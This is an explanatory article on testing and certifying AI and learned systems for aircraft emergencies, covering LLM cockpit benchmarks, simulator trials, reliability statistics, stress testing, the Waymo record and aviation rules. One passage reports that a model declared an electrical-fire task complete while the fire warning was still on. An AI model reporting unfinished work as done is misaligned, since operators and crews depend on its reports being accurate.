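In 54 of its 60 failed runs, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved every critical goal but left some other step undone, so the headline figure understates its performance. It achieved all the critical goals in at least 213 of 219 runs, or 97%, and broke a safety constraint in only six. Some unfinished steps matter more than others. Leaving the cabin heater off after a fire would probably hurt nobody, but leaving a battery connected during a fire could keep the fire burning.

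Success also varied greatly between emergencies. In the two procedures that resemble parts of Flight 1549, the models had opposite strengths. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 22 of 24 runs of a Cessna landing without engine power, but in only two of six when the engine failed just after take-off. Gemini 3.5 Flash succeeded in six of 24 and five of six, respectively. In an engine fire on the Piper, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in one of 12 runs and Gemini in eight. The overall ranking is a poor guide to which model would do best in a particular emergency.

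### Plausible reasons and forgotten steps

Yuan and colleagues read all 557 failed runs of four models that returned their reasoning as text. In 39% of these runs, a model gave a reason for an action that contradicted the aircraft's handbook. For example, in response to an engine fire on the Piper, three of the four models closed the cowl flap, which controls the cooling air around the engine, to starve the fire of oxygen. The handbook calls for the cowl flap to be open.

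A more common problem, found in 54% of the runs, was that a model left out a step it had carried out in another run of the same kind of emergency, and gave no reason. GPT-5.6 Sol was not among the four models in this analysis, but its omissions look similar. In 22 of the 25 recorded cases, it had performed the missing step in another attempt at the same task. More aviation knowledge would do little to prevent such lapses, but a simple program that ticked off each step and flagged an unfinished checklist might prevent many of them.

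In one run with an electrical fire, DeepSeek-v4-pro failed in a way that resembles human error. It chose to leave the standby battery armed, so the fire never went out. It read the fire warning repeatedly but treated it as one that might stay on until a system reset. It then opened the vents, restored electrical power and declared the task complete while the warning was still on. The correct information was available throughout, as it was for the Air France 447 crew once their airspeed readings had recovered.

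### Failures that cluster by task

GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 72.6% of runs overall, and in all three runs on 39 of the 73 tasks (53.4%). If every run had the same independent chance of success, it would have succeeded all three times on about 28 tasks (0.726³ = 0.38, or 38%). If it had always succeeded on some tasks and always failed on the rest, the figure would have been 72.6%. The actual result lies between the two, so the failures cluster on certain tasks, but chance also plays a part.

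Both of the model's results are close to what would be expected if it always succeeded on 48% of the tasks and had a 47.5% chance of success in each run of the others. Its overall success rate would then be 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.475, or about 73%, and it would succeed three times in a row on 0.48 + 0.52 × 0.475³, or about 54%, of the tasks.

Clustered failures matter if engineers hope to make a model more reliable by running three copies and going with the majority, as some automatic landing systems do with autopilots. If each copy of GPT-5.6 Sol failed independently, at least two of three would succeed 82% of the time. But the copies do well together on easy tasks and tend to fail together on hard ones, so the figure is 72%, no better than a single copy.

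An advantage of clustering is that testing can reveal which procedures a model handles badly. Engineers can then give those procedures to other software or improve the instructions, but only for emergencies they thought to test.

### What the models were spared

AeroCopilotBench tested models only as the pilot monitoring, with instructions that a human captain was handling the controls and choosing where to land. It therefore did not test two of the four tasks in an emergency, and it assumed that someone else was doing them well.

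The simulated cockpit also changed only when the model acted, so a slow answer did not affect the outcome. GPT-5.6 Sol took an average of 13.4 turns per run, each of which could include several tool calls. If each turn took five seconds, an average run would last 67 seconds, and at 15 seconds a turn it would last 201. Flight 1549 had 212 seconds between the bird strike and landing in the river.

The test was harder than real life in one respect, because the models had no emergency handbook or checklist lookup tool and had to remember each procedure. Human crews have the checklist, though they may lack the time to read it. Giving the models the handbook would probably correct some of their errors about particular aircraft, such as the closed cowl flap, but Yuan and colleagues did not test this. They also did not give the same tasks to human pilots, so the results cannot show whether the best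 model was better or worse than a competent first officer.

Every task also had a published procedure, so AeroCopilotBench measures how well models handle emergencies that the handbook covers. Its results do not show how models would handle a failure with no procedure, such as the loss of all hydraulics on United Flight 232.

### Claude in a simulated Cessna

The clearest test of a language model flying an aeroplane is an informal trial from April 2026. An experimenter asked Claude, working through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, to fly a Cessna in the commercial simulator X-Plane. Claude took off three times, crashed twice and never landed.

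Claude, a general-purpose model with no special training as a pilot, flew by writing basic autopilot programs and correcting them after each failure. *claude flies cessna*, posted on ai-blogpost.vercel.app and dated 14 April 2026, describes how Claude replaced a complicated control loop with a simpler one that moved the controls in proportion to the error and limited how fast they could move. On the third attempt, the aircraft climbed smoothly and held its heading and altitude fairly well, though it overshot some of its target altitudes.

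The last crash came during a gap of about 20 seconds when no control program was running. This is another form of the response-time problem, because Claude could take its time revising a program only if the old one kept flying the aircraft. An ordinary autopilot that took over between programs might well have prevented the crash. This set-up could not land even an undamaged light aircraft in normal conditions, though the trial was too small to give a success rate.

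A more systematic test of models that write control software used a small indoor drone. Anthropic's *Project Pilot* describes Drone-Bench, which the company Andon Labs built and ran on 15 models up to mid-2026. The models had to write software for five parts of one job: mapping an office from video, locating the drone, navigating between rooms, recognising a person and following them. The baseline was software that people had written with the help of coding agents.

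The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched or beat that standard on four of the five parts in at least one of ten simulated runs, but on only three parts on average. Across the models, average performance reached the level of the best single runs about six months later. When Andon Labs let Fable 5's software fly a real drone, it followed a person more closely than the reference software did. But errors in its map made it mistake a wall for a doorway, and the drone flew into the wall. Progress has been quick, and the remaining weakness was largely in mapping. That might matter less in an airliner, which already has accurate maps and satellite positioning, but the inconsistency between runs would matter more.

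### Airliner emergencies

The nearest thing to a test of a language model in an airliner emergency is an advisory system from Stanford University. *LeRAAT* (Schlichting, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2025) connected OpenAI's GPT-4o to a simulated Airbus A320neo in X-Plane. When a warning appears or the pilot asks a question, the software collects the flight data, warning messages, weather and a list of nearby runways. It then searches the aircraft's manuals for the ten most relevant passages and sends everything to the model, which writes short advice for the pilot but does not control the aircraft.

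In March 2025 the researchers reported on three professional pilots who had flown two scenarios with the system. In one, the fuel in the two wings became unbalanced on a flight from Miami to San Francisco. The system identified a possible leak, which the Air Transat crew had failed to diagnose in 2001, and ranked the airports the pilot could divert to. In the other, two hydraulic pumps failed on final approach to Seattle in poor weather. The system advised the pilot to continue and land, because more aircraft systems might fail if the flight went on.

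All three pilots valued the system's suggestions for where to divert, and those who followed its advice resolved the problem sooner than those who did not. With so few flights, the difference could easily be due to chance. The pilots also wanted to speak to the system instead of typing, which would matter a lot to a crew with three and a half minutes left. Kochenderfer, one of the researchers, told CNN in 2026 that AI assistance was a promising way to improve safety but that the industry had "a long way to go" in strengthening the technology and earning trust.

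Supercar Blondie's *Man experiments whether ChatGPT can land an Airbus A320* describes a less formal trial in a professional A320 simulator in Spain. A man told ChatGPT that both pilots were missing, and it guided him for about 50 minutes to what the article calls a rough landing. A person moved the controls. With a working aircraft and no pilot, the trial resembles Garmin's emergency much more than the Hudson ditching.

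### The newest models

As of early December 2026, no cockpit test of GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 appears to have been published. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, has the best score in AeroCopilotBench, and LeRAAT's results come from an even older model.

Newer models would probably do better on procedures, but by how much is unknown. DrivingBench provides some evidence about control, since it tested both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, GPT-6 Astra. Sol covered about 6% of the course on its best attempt, and Astra completed it. The course was short, the car moved at walking pace or slower, and each model had no more than three attempts, but the improvement is large.

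In September 2026, the researcher Yuntian Deng had GPT-6 Astra fly a toy helicopter in the video game *Grand Theft Auto: Vice City*. PlayGround.ru's *Нейросеть GPT-6 Astra попыталась пройти знаменитую миссию с вертолетиком* reports that the model could not control the helicopter in real time and began pausing the game before each move. Even then, it delivered only one of four bombs before it hit a building and crashed. The same model finished the puzzle game *Portal* that month, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*, but that game also stopped while the model worked out each move.

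Both games are weak evidence about aircraft. The helicopter has unusual physics, and the model saw it only through screenshots, whereas an airliner's computers could supply exact speeds and angles. A fairer test would use an airliner simulator that does not pause and leave the second-by-second flying to an autopilot. A current model would have the handbook and the aircraft's data, and would have to handle an unannounced failure.

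## How much testing would be needed to show reliability

Passing such a test once would show very little. How many successes a system would need depends on the success rate its developers claim.

### A run of successes

Let *p* be the probability that a system fails in any one test. If the tests are independent, it succeeds *n* times in a row with probability

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose engineers want to show that a system succeeds at least 99% of the time. A system with a success rate of exactly 99% would pass 100 tests in a row 37% of the time, and a somewhat worse system would often do so too, so 100 straight successes are not convincing. The 99% system would pass 299 tests in a row only 4.95% of the time. After 299 straight successes, engineers can therefore claim a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. This means that a system below the standard would have had less than a 5% chance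 of passing all 299 tests, not that this particular system has a 95% chance of meeting the standard.

When *p* is small, the number of tests is roughly 3/*p*.

| Successes in a row | Success rate shown with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 9 | 72% |
| 24 | 88% |
| 59 | 95% |
| 299 | 99% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% |

Most of the results so far belong near the top of this table. Garmin's emergency autoland has one recorded emergency landing. The learned controller on the Citation met its specification in all nine trials in which the landing gear and flaps were set beforehand. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the procedure for a Cessna landing without power in 22 of 24 runs, and even 24 out of 24 would have shown a reliability of only 88%.

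A single failure raises the number of tests needed to support the 99% claim from 299 to 473. Even a system that succeeds 99.9% of the time has about a 26% chance of failing at least once in 299 tests.

The same reasoning applies to failures per hour. If a system fails at a constant rate *λ*, it survives *t* hours with probability e^(−*λt*). The usual target for catastrophic failures in airliners is no more than one per billion hours. To show that a system meets this target, testers need about 3 billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying day and night, or 82 years for ten thousand airliners flying ten hours a day.

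Testing emergencies directly takes far less time. In the earlier example of an emergency that arises once in 10 million flight hours, a 99% success rate was enough to limit the resulting fatal accidents to one per billion hours. Running 299 realistic tests of that emergency could support a claim that would otherwise require billions of hours of ordinary flying. But the tests would not show how often the system causes trouble on normal flights, for example by taking over when nothing is wrong.

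### Why testing alone falls short

Two papers from 1993 set out the classic case against relying on tests. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA considered a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, which is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

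Software developers usually fix the faults that testing reveals, so Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment to project how reliability would improve as faults were removed. Removing six faults from one program had cut its failure probability per input from 98% to under 0.1%. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the last fault would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear.

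The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* by Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, and developers remove them. The remaining faults are harder to find, and removing each one improves reliability less. In one command-and-control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold.

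A repair can also introduce a new fault, so some of the evidence from before the repair no longer applies. This problem is probably worse for a learned controller. An engineer can often repair ordinary software by changing a few lines, but retraining a neural network may change all its weights, including those that produce behaviour that had already passed testing.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. Ten thousand computers, each simulating flight at 100 times real speed, would complete 3 billion hours in about four months, so the time needed no longer rules out simulated testing. Accuracy is the harder problem, because the simulator would have to reproduce, at the right frequency, events so rare that they may not yet have happened to any aircraft.

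Littlewood and Strigini also put the problem in Bayesian terms, which means starting with a degree of belief and revising it as evidence arrives. For an observer with no prior opinion about a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, they give

probability of no failure in the next *t* hours = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

If a program has run for 1,000 hours without a failure, an observer who knows only that record would give it a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a one-in-a-million chance of running another billion. Anyone much more confident than that must have other evidence.

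### Evidence from before the tests

Engineers also have evidence from design reviews, code checks and the performance of similar products, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that this was enough. If a development method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), or 92% after ten successes. Even that figure depends on the new project resembling the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to measure how closely, say, an automatic landing system resembles a fly-by-wire system.

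Yet regulators do certify flight software, and it has a very good record. With the computer scientist John Rushby, the same researchers later proposed an explanation in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014). They suggested that careful development gives regulators confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. Let *f* be the probability that this is true, and *q* the probability of failure on each flight if it is not. Then

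probability of *n* flights without failure = *f* + (1 − *f*)(1 − *q*)ⁿ

The probability that the software is free of faults does not shrink as the number of flights grows. If regulators are 99% sure that it has no faults, they can be at least 99% sure that it will never fail, however long the fleet flies.

Early service then adds to this confidence. Suppose the regulators start only 90% sure, and the software completes 1,000 flights without failing. Even with the least favourable value of *q*, the formula gives a 97% chance that the next 1,000 flights will also be failure-free, compared with 50% for the observer who had no prior opinion. Regulators can therefore approve a small fleet for a few months and use its record to justify a larger one. Rushby and colleagues call this "bootstrapping". *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*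 (2026) describes a similar method for driverless cars, in which each stage of deployment depends on a cautious prediction from the stage before.

This is a plausible account of how certification works for fixed-rule automation, though Rushby and his colleagues offered it as a theory to test. It is harder to apply to a learned controller. Inspectors can check ordinary code line by line against written requirements, but they cannot check a network's weights this way, so a high value of *f* would be hard to justify. Bootstrapping is also slow for rare emergencies. If an emergency arises once in 10 million flight hours, a fleet that flies a million hours has about a 90% chance of never encountering it. A clean record would then show only that the system had caused no trouble on ordinary flights.

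The amount of testing saved depends heavily on the starting belief. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) calculates this for driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the 3/*p* rule, a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it was at least as safe, a figure the research organisation RAND had already published.

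Zhao and colleagues then assumed that engineers had some confidence before any road tests that their cars were 100 times safer than human drivers. They did not specify the engineers' other beliefs, and used whichever ones were least favourable to the car.

| Starting point | Fatality-free miles needed |
|---|---|
| 90% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | 69 million |
| Standard calculation without a starting belief | 275 million |
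| 10% confidence that the cars are 100 times safer | 476 million |

The strong belief cuts the driving required by three-quarters, so it needs to be justified. The researchers suggest that the justification could come from a simple safety system that engineers can check thoroughly. Their calculation also assumes that every mile carries the same risk and that the car does not change, although developers keep updating the software. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako, 2025) extends this approach to predict the worst-case chance that software will run without failing.

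Experience in one setting is weaker evidence of reliability in another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which engineers start out 80% confident that a car meets its target. After 200 failure-free scenarios in a new setting, their confidence rises to 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old setting raises it only to 89.9%, even though the new setting is easier. Millions of routine flights might be even weaker evidence about a flight with a damaged wing, because the conditions differ much more.

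### Redundancy

Another proposal is to build several versions of the system and have them vote. Suppose there are three programs, each fails on one input in a million, and their failures are independent. The system fails only when at least two programs fail on the same input, which happens on about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input a second, the system would fail about once in 100 million hours. If the programs tend to fail together, the failure rate could be as high as once in 100 hours.

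Programs written separately tend to fail together. In one experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini point out that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures cluster by task in the same way.

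Testers could easily miss a tendency for two programs to fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, both programs fail together once in 10 million hours, 1,000 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. That is still so rare that a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

A better argument is available when one of two programs is very simple. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, consider a complex program paired with one so simple that engineers can plausibly believe it is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, give the resulting limit:

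probability that both fail ≤ (probability that the complex program fails) × (probability that the simple one is imperfect)

If the complex program fails in one emergency in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple one is imperfect, the pair fails in at most one emergency in 100,000. This does not require the two programs to fail independently.

Using two programs requires that either one can make the situation safe by itself. In a nuclear power station, a simple program can shut down the reactor. An aircraft that has lost engine power has no equivalent to a shutdown, because a pilot or program must still choose a landing place and reach it. A simple program could hold a safe gliding speed, which would have helped on Flight 1549, but it could not correct a bad choice of landing place.

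Engineers can also accept less reliable software if it has a backup. British guidance for nuclear power stations did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so other equipment had to provide the rest of the protection. In an airliner, the pilots can provide it. If they recovered from nine out of ten software failures, the software could fail ten times as often for the same accident rate. But an emergency that the software can't handle may well be hard for the pilots too, and they would have less time to deal with it.

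### Finding rare failures faster

Random tests mostly repeat easy cases. To learn more from each run, engineers can deliberately choose harder conditions and then correct for having done so. This method is called importance sampling. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, give the standard estimator:

failure probability ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *f*(*x*ᵢ)

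Here *x*ᵢ is the set of conditions in test *i*, such as the wind and the distance to the runway. *p*(*x*ᵢ) is how likely those conditions are in real operation, and *q*(*x*ᵢ) is how likely they are in the tests. *f*(*x*ᵢ) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it succeeds. The fraction *p*/*q* gives less weight to failures in conditions that the testers made more common than they really are.

Suppose a violent gust strikes one approach in 10,000, and a landing system fails in half of those approaches and in no others. The true failure probability is 0.00005, and 1,000 random tests would probably contain no gust. If the testers put a gust into half of their 1,000 tests, they see about 250 failures. They then weight each failure by the gust's real frequency divided by its frequency in the tests, which is 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The estimate is 250 × 0.0002/1,000 = 0.00005, which matches the true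 probability.

Moss and his colleagues applied the method to a neural network that finds the runway in camera images for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They generated images in the X-Plane simulator at approach angles from 1° to 7° and distances from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and counted a failure whenever the network did not detect the runway. To save time, they fitted a fast statistical model to the results and used it to choose the next tests, concentrating on conditions where the outcome was uncertain or failure seemed likely.

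The researchers also tried the method on simpler problems whose answers they knew. In the one designed to resemble the runway detector, ordinary random testing gave no usable estimate in the 252,500 runs allowed, while their method needed orders of magnitude fewer. The developers were using the method to support the aircraft's FAA certification. But the estimate covers only the conditions the researchers varied, and it depends on their assumption about how often each occurs. An emergency landing would involve many more variables, which are much harder to search through. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) extended importance sampling to systems that make a long series of decisions. Its method gave more accurate estimates than older ones on four test systems.

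Importance sampling can also make a system look safer than it is. If the landing system in the example also failed when ice blocked a sensor, but the testers never simulated ice, the estimate would stay at 0.00005 however often ice caused a failure. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies the method to language models, describes a milder form of the problem, in which the estimate becomes unstable and can collapse when the tests rarely include a likely kind of failure.

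### Searching for a collision

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system can fail. A second program controls the disturbances in a simulation, such as the wind or the movements of other aircraft, and learns by trial and error to make the system fail. It earns a bonus for causing a failure and loses points if the run ends without one, with a larger penalty the further the system was from failing. It also scores more for likely disturbances than for unlikely ones, which discourages it from relying on unrealistic conditions.

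*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) reports a search for failures in simulations of prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In each simulated encounter, the search varied how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. A failure meant two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. Ordinary random testing found none in the two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

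These percentages are not failure rates, because the search was designed to cause failures and the encounters were already likely to bring the aircraft close together. In ordinary simulations of nearly 6 million encounters, ACAS X failed in about 1.7 of every 10,000, roughly 20% fewer than the system it was meant to replace.

The search was more useful for showing how failures happen. In some encounters, the aircraft crossed altitudes during the five seconds a pilot took to respond, so the instruction sent them towards each other. In others, three aircraft received conflicting messages and all followed the same climb instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it. The simulation assumed perfect sensors and pilots who always obeyed after a fixed delay, so it could not find failures caused by a bad reading or a confused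 crew.

Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tried the approach on a commercial self-driving truck's software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. In simulation, another vehicle cut in front of the truck while errors disturbed its estimate of that vehicle's position. Ordinary random testing produced no collisions in 2,000 runs. By the 3/*p* rule, this shows with 95% confidence that the truck collides in fewer than about 0.15% of such runs.

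Adaptive stress testing then caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, though nearly all the collisions followed a similar pattern. Another method, which trains a model of the type used to generate images to produce varied and likely sensor errors, caused nine collisions in 300 runs. The truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid four of these, and Warner and colleagues attributed the other five to the software. Software can therefore pass thousands of random tests and still have failures that a directed search finds within hours.

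A search that finds no failures does little to prove that a system is reliable. The review *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025) notes that neither stress testing nor failure estimation guarantees how a system will perform, because they do not cover every scenario. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) gives statistical guarantees for estimates made from a limited number of samples, but those guarantees hold only for the simulated system.

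### Emergencies missing from the tests

All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use, but nobody can design tests for emergencies that nobody has imagined. Suppose 95% of real emergencies are of kinds that the developers tested. A system that handles 99% of those emergencies and none of the rest succeeds about 94% of the time overall. A million more tests of the same kinds could raise its proven overall success rate to 95% at most.

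Airlines could estimate the size of that 5% from the maintenance logs they already keep. Suppose an airline records 500 malfunctions and sorts them by kind, and 25 of them are the only example of their kind. By a standard statistical estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, about 25/500, or 5%, of future malfunctions will be of a kind not yet on the list. This would be better than a guess, although the estimate depends on how finely the airline divides the kinds and doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

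Errors in the simulator are as serious, because every simulated landing repeats them. If the simulator is wrong about how an aircraft flies with part of its wing missing, 10,000 successful landings are no better evidence than a few. Suppose engineers think there is a 10% chance that the simulator is so wrong about a certain kind of damage that its results are useless. However many simulations they run, at least that 10% remains in doubt. They could reduce it with wind-tunnel measurements, flights of damaged scale models such as NASA's AirSTAR, or data recovered from accidents. They could also test the controller on many versions of the damaged aircraft to see whether small errors in the simulator matter.

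### Hidden failures

Tests would be harder to prepare for if an independent team devised the failures and kept them secret until the developers had handed over a finished system. The team could take some failures from recent maintenance logs and combine others in ways that no checklist covers. Casner's experiment with 747 pilots gives a reason to expect worse results from such a test than from a familiar one.

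The number of different aircraft failures tested matters more than the number of runs. Landing safely in 299 variations on the Hudson ditching shows only that a system can handle that kind of emergency. If it lands safely in all 59 different failures drawn at random from a large collection, we can be 95% confident that it can handle at least 95% of that collection.

The team would also have to decide beforehand which emergencies a perfect pilot could survive, because four of the nine truck collisions were unavoidable. Testing airline crews on the same failures would show whether the tests were unreasonably hard.

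Developers can properly use a hidden test only once. After they have seen a failure and changed the system to handle it, they need a new test. Famous accidents are especially poor tests for language models, because their training data probably includes detailed accounts of Flight 1549 and Flight 232.

Even if the test scenarios are kept secret from the developers, independent testers may overlook the same emergencies the developers did. Knight and Leveson's programmers worked separately and still made mistakes on the same inputs. A mixed team of pilots, mechanics and accident investigators would probably overlook fewer emergencies, but errors in the simulator could still affect their tests.

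### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars provide by far the largest record of machine learning controlling vehicles that carry the public. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and were adding about 50 million every three months. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 271.3 million miles, that is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected with human drivers. Waymo also reports 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

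These are the company's own figures, and the human rate is partly an estimate. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that Waymo raised the human injury figures by 32% to allow for crashes that drivers never report. The insurers' research institute IIHS made its own comparison, using 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. It found that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer crashes with injuries and 68% fewer crashes of all kinds than human drivers, although in Austin they had slightly more crashes of all kinds.

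Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) say it is unfair to compare new cars full of sensors with the average human driver's car, and that much of the benefit may come from automatic emergency braking. These objections matter for judging the software alone, but less to a passenger choosing between a Waymo and a human-driven car. Overall, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people in the cities where they operate.

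The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles that RAND calculated would be needed, but RAND assumed no fatalities over that distance. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one death, in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. The Waymo car may not have been at fault, but the human death rate also includes crashes that the driver did not cause. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal accidents over the same distance, too few for a meaningful comparison. Waymo has not yet driven enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

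Showing that a system meets the target for airliners would take even more testing. Waymo's cars have driven for about 14 million hours, assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour. That is less than 0.5% of the 3 billion hours needed to show a rate of one failure per billion hours.

The cars have also met situations that were hard to predict from their average record. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dead light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. The whole fleet relied on the same staff, and so many cars asked at once that the replies were slow. Cars stood still and blocked streets until Waymo suspended the service. An airline that relied on remote pilots to help its aircraft in an emergency would face the same risk if one event, such as a failure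 of satellite navigation, affected many flights at once.

That same month, Waymo recalled its software because cars had illegally driven past school buses stopped to let children on or off. Austin's school district reported more cases even after the company had changed the software to prevent them. Stopped school buses are common, and the cars had already driven more than 100 million miles. In May 2026, Waymo stopped using motorways in several cities while it improved how its cars dealt with roadworks.

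According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that overall safety figures can draw attention away from such cases. The averages show that the cars are safer in ordinary traffic. The unexpected cases are more relevant to airliner emergencies because they show how the cars behave in situations their developers had not prepared them for well enough.

In San Francisco, the cars that couldn't handle the situation could stop and wait for help, and Waymo could take them off the road. That caused traffic jams, but a stationary car is usually fairly safe. An airliner has to keep moving to stay in the air. With working engines and enough fuel, it can circle while its crew or software works on the problem, as Qantas Flight 32 did for nearly two hours. Without engines, it will reach the ground within minutes, whether or not the problem has been solved.

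## What regulators require, and how a learned system could meet it

Regulators require an aircraft system's dangerous failures to be rare, and the manufacturer has to show this before the aircraft carries passengers. The system doesn't have to cope with every situation. For large airliners, the main US rule is 14 CFR 25.1309. EASA's equivalent is CS 25.1309, and the FAA amended its rule in 2024 to bring the two closer together.

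### The worse the effect, the rarer the failure

Engineers list the ways each system can fail and classify each failure by its worst likely effect.

| Class | Effect | Highest allowed rate |
|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, or a significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people, or a crew too overloaded to rely on | 1 in 10 million |
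| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The rule uses phrases such as "extremely improbable", and the guidance published with it gives the figures. The rule also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is.

The figure of one in a billion came from the record of earlier airliners. They had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failed systems caused roughly a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner had about 100 possible catastrophic failures and allowed each an equal share of that rate.

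The classification depends on what engineers assume about pilots. Boeing rated an unintended activation of MCAS on the 737 MAX as less than catastrophic, partly because it expected pilots to counter it quickly, and that rating allowed the software to rely on a single sensor.

The rule is much stricter about an emergency autopilot taking over by mistake than about it failing in an emergency. Both engines fail once in 10 million flight hours, so a system that takes over when that happens needs only a 99% success rate to meet the limit of one failure in a billion hours. But a fault could make it take over during a normal landing on any flight. If pilots could not recover, the fault itself would have to be rarer than one in a billion hours. It may be easier to make the system good enough in an emergency than to make it harmless the rest of the time.

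### From requirement to code

Software doesn't wear out, and testing cannot establish a failure rate as low as one failure in a billion hours. Regulators therefore look at how engineers developed the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, published in 2011, which Europe uses as ED-12C. It has five levels, and software whose failure could be catastrophic must meet the strictest, Level A, which has 71 objectives.

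The main idea is traceability, which means inspectors must be able to follow every requirement down to the code and every piece of code back to a requirement. For example, a requirement could be that the auxiliary power unit starts if the aircraft is airborne and both engines have lost thrust, a rule that would have helped on Flight 1549. Engineers would break this requirement into more detailed ones and write code for each.

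Level A testing must also show that each condition independently affects the result. The rule has three conditions (airborne, left engine failed, right engine failed), so four tests are enough. In one test, all three conditions are true and the unit starts. In each of the other three, a different condition is false and the unit does not start.

This process finds code that does not meet its requirements, but it can miss a bad requirement. If the engineers had defined lost thrust as an engine core turning too slowly to drive its generator, below about 54% of its rated speed, the code could have passed every test. But on Flight 1549 it would have waited more than two minutes to start the unit, because the left core was still turning at 83%. Most serious accidents involving software have come from flawed requirements. The MCAS accidents are an example, since the software largely did what its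 designers had specified.

A trained network fits this process badly. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies inputs by weights, but the behaviour comes from the weights, and no single weight implements "recognise a failed engine". Coverage tests also show little, because a single input can run nearly every line of the code. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation regulators, notes that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and the learning process that produced it. In its guidance, EASA therefore asks for evidence about both, including how developers chose and labelled the data and whether the data represent the conditions of use.

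### The AI rules in late 2026

EASA sorts AI systems into levels by how much they leave to people. A Level 0 system gathers and analyses information but isn't linked to any decision. Level 1 assists a person, and Level 2 can act automatically under human oversight. Level 3, advanced automation, runs with little or no human intervention during operation. The Stanford system that advised A320 pilots would be Level 1. An emergency autopilot for an unconscious crew would be Level 3 if it used AI, but Garmin's emergency autoland follows fixed rules instead.

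In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed rules for AI. Comments closed in March 2026, and *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that the agency had not yet responded. EASA plans a second proposal that would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. It already applies its earlier AI guidance to some certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements written for a product that existing rules do not fully cover.

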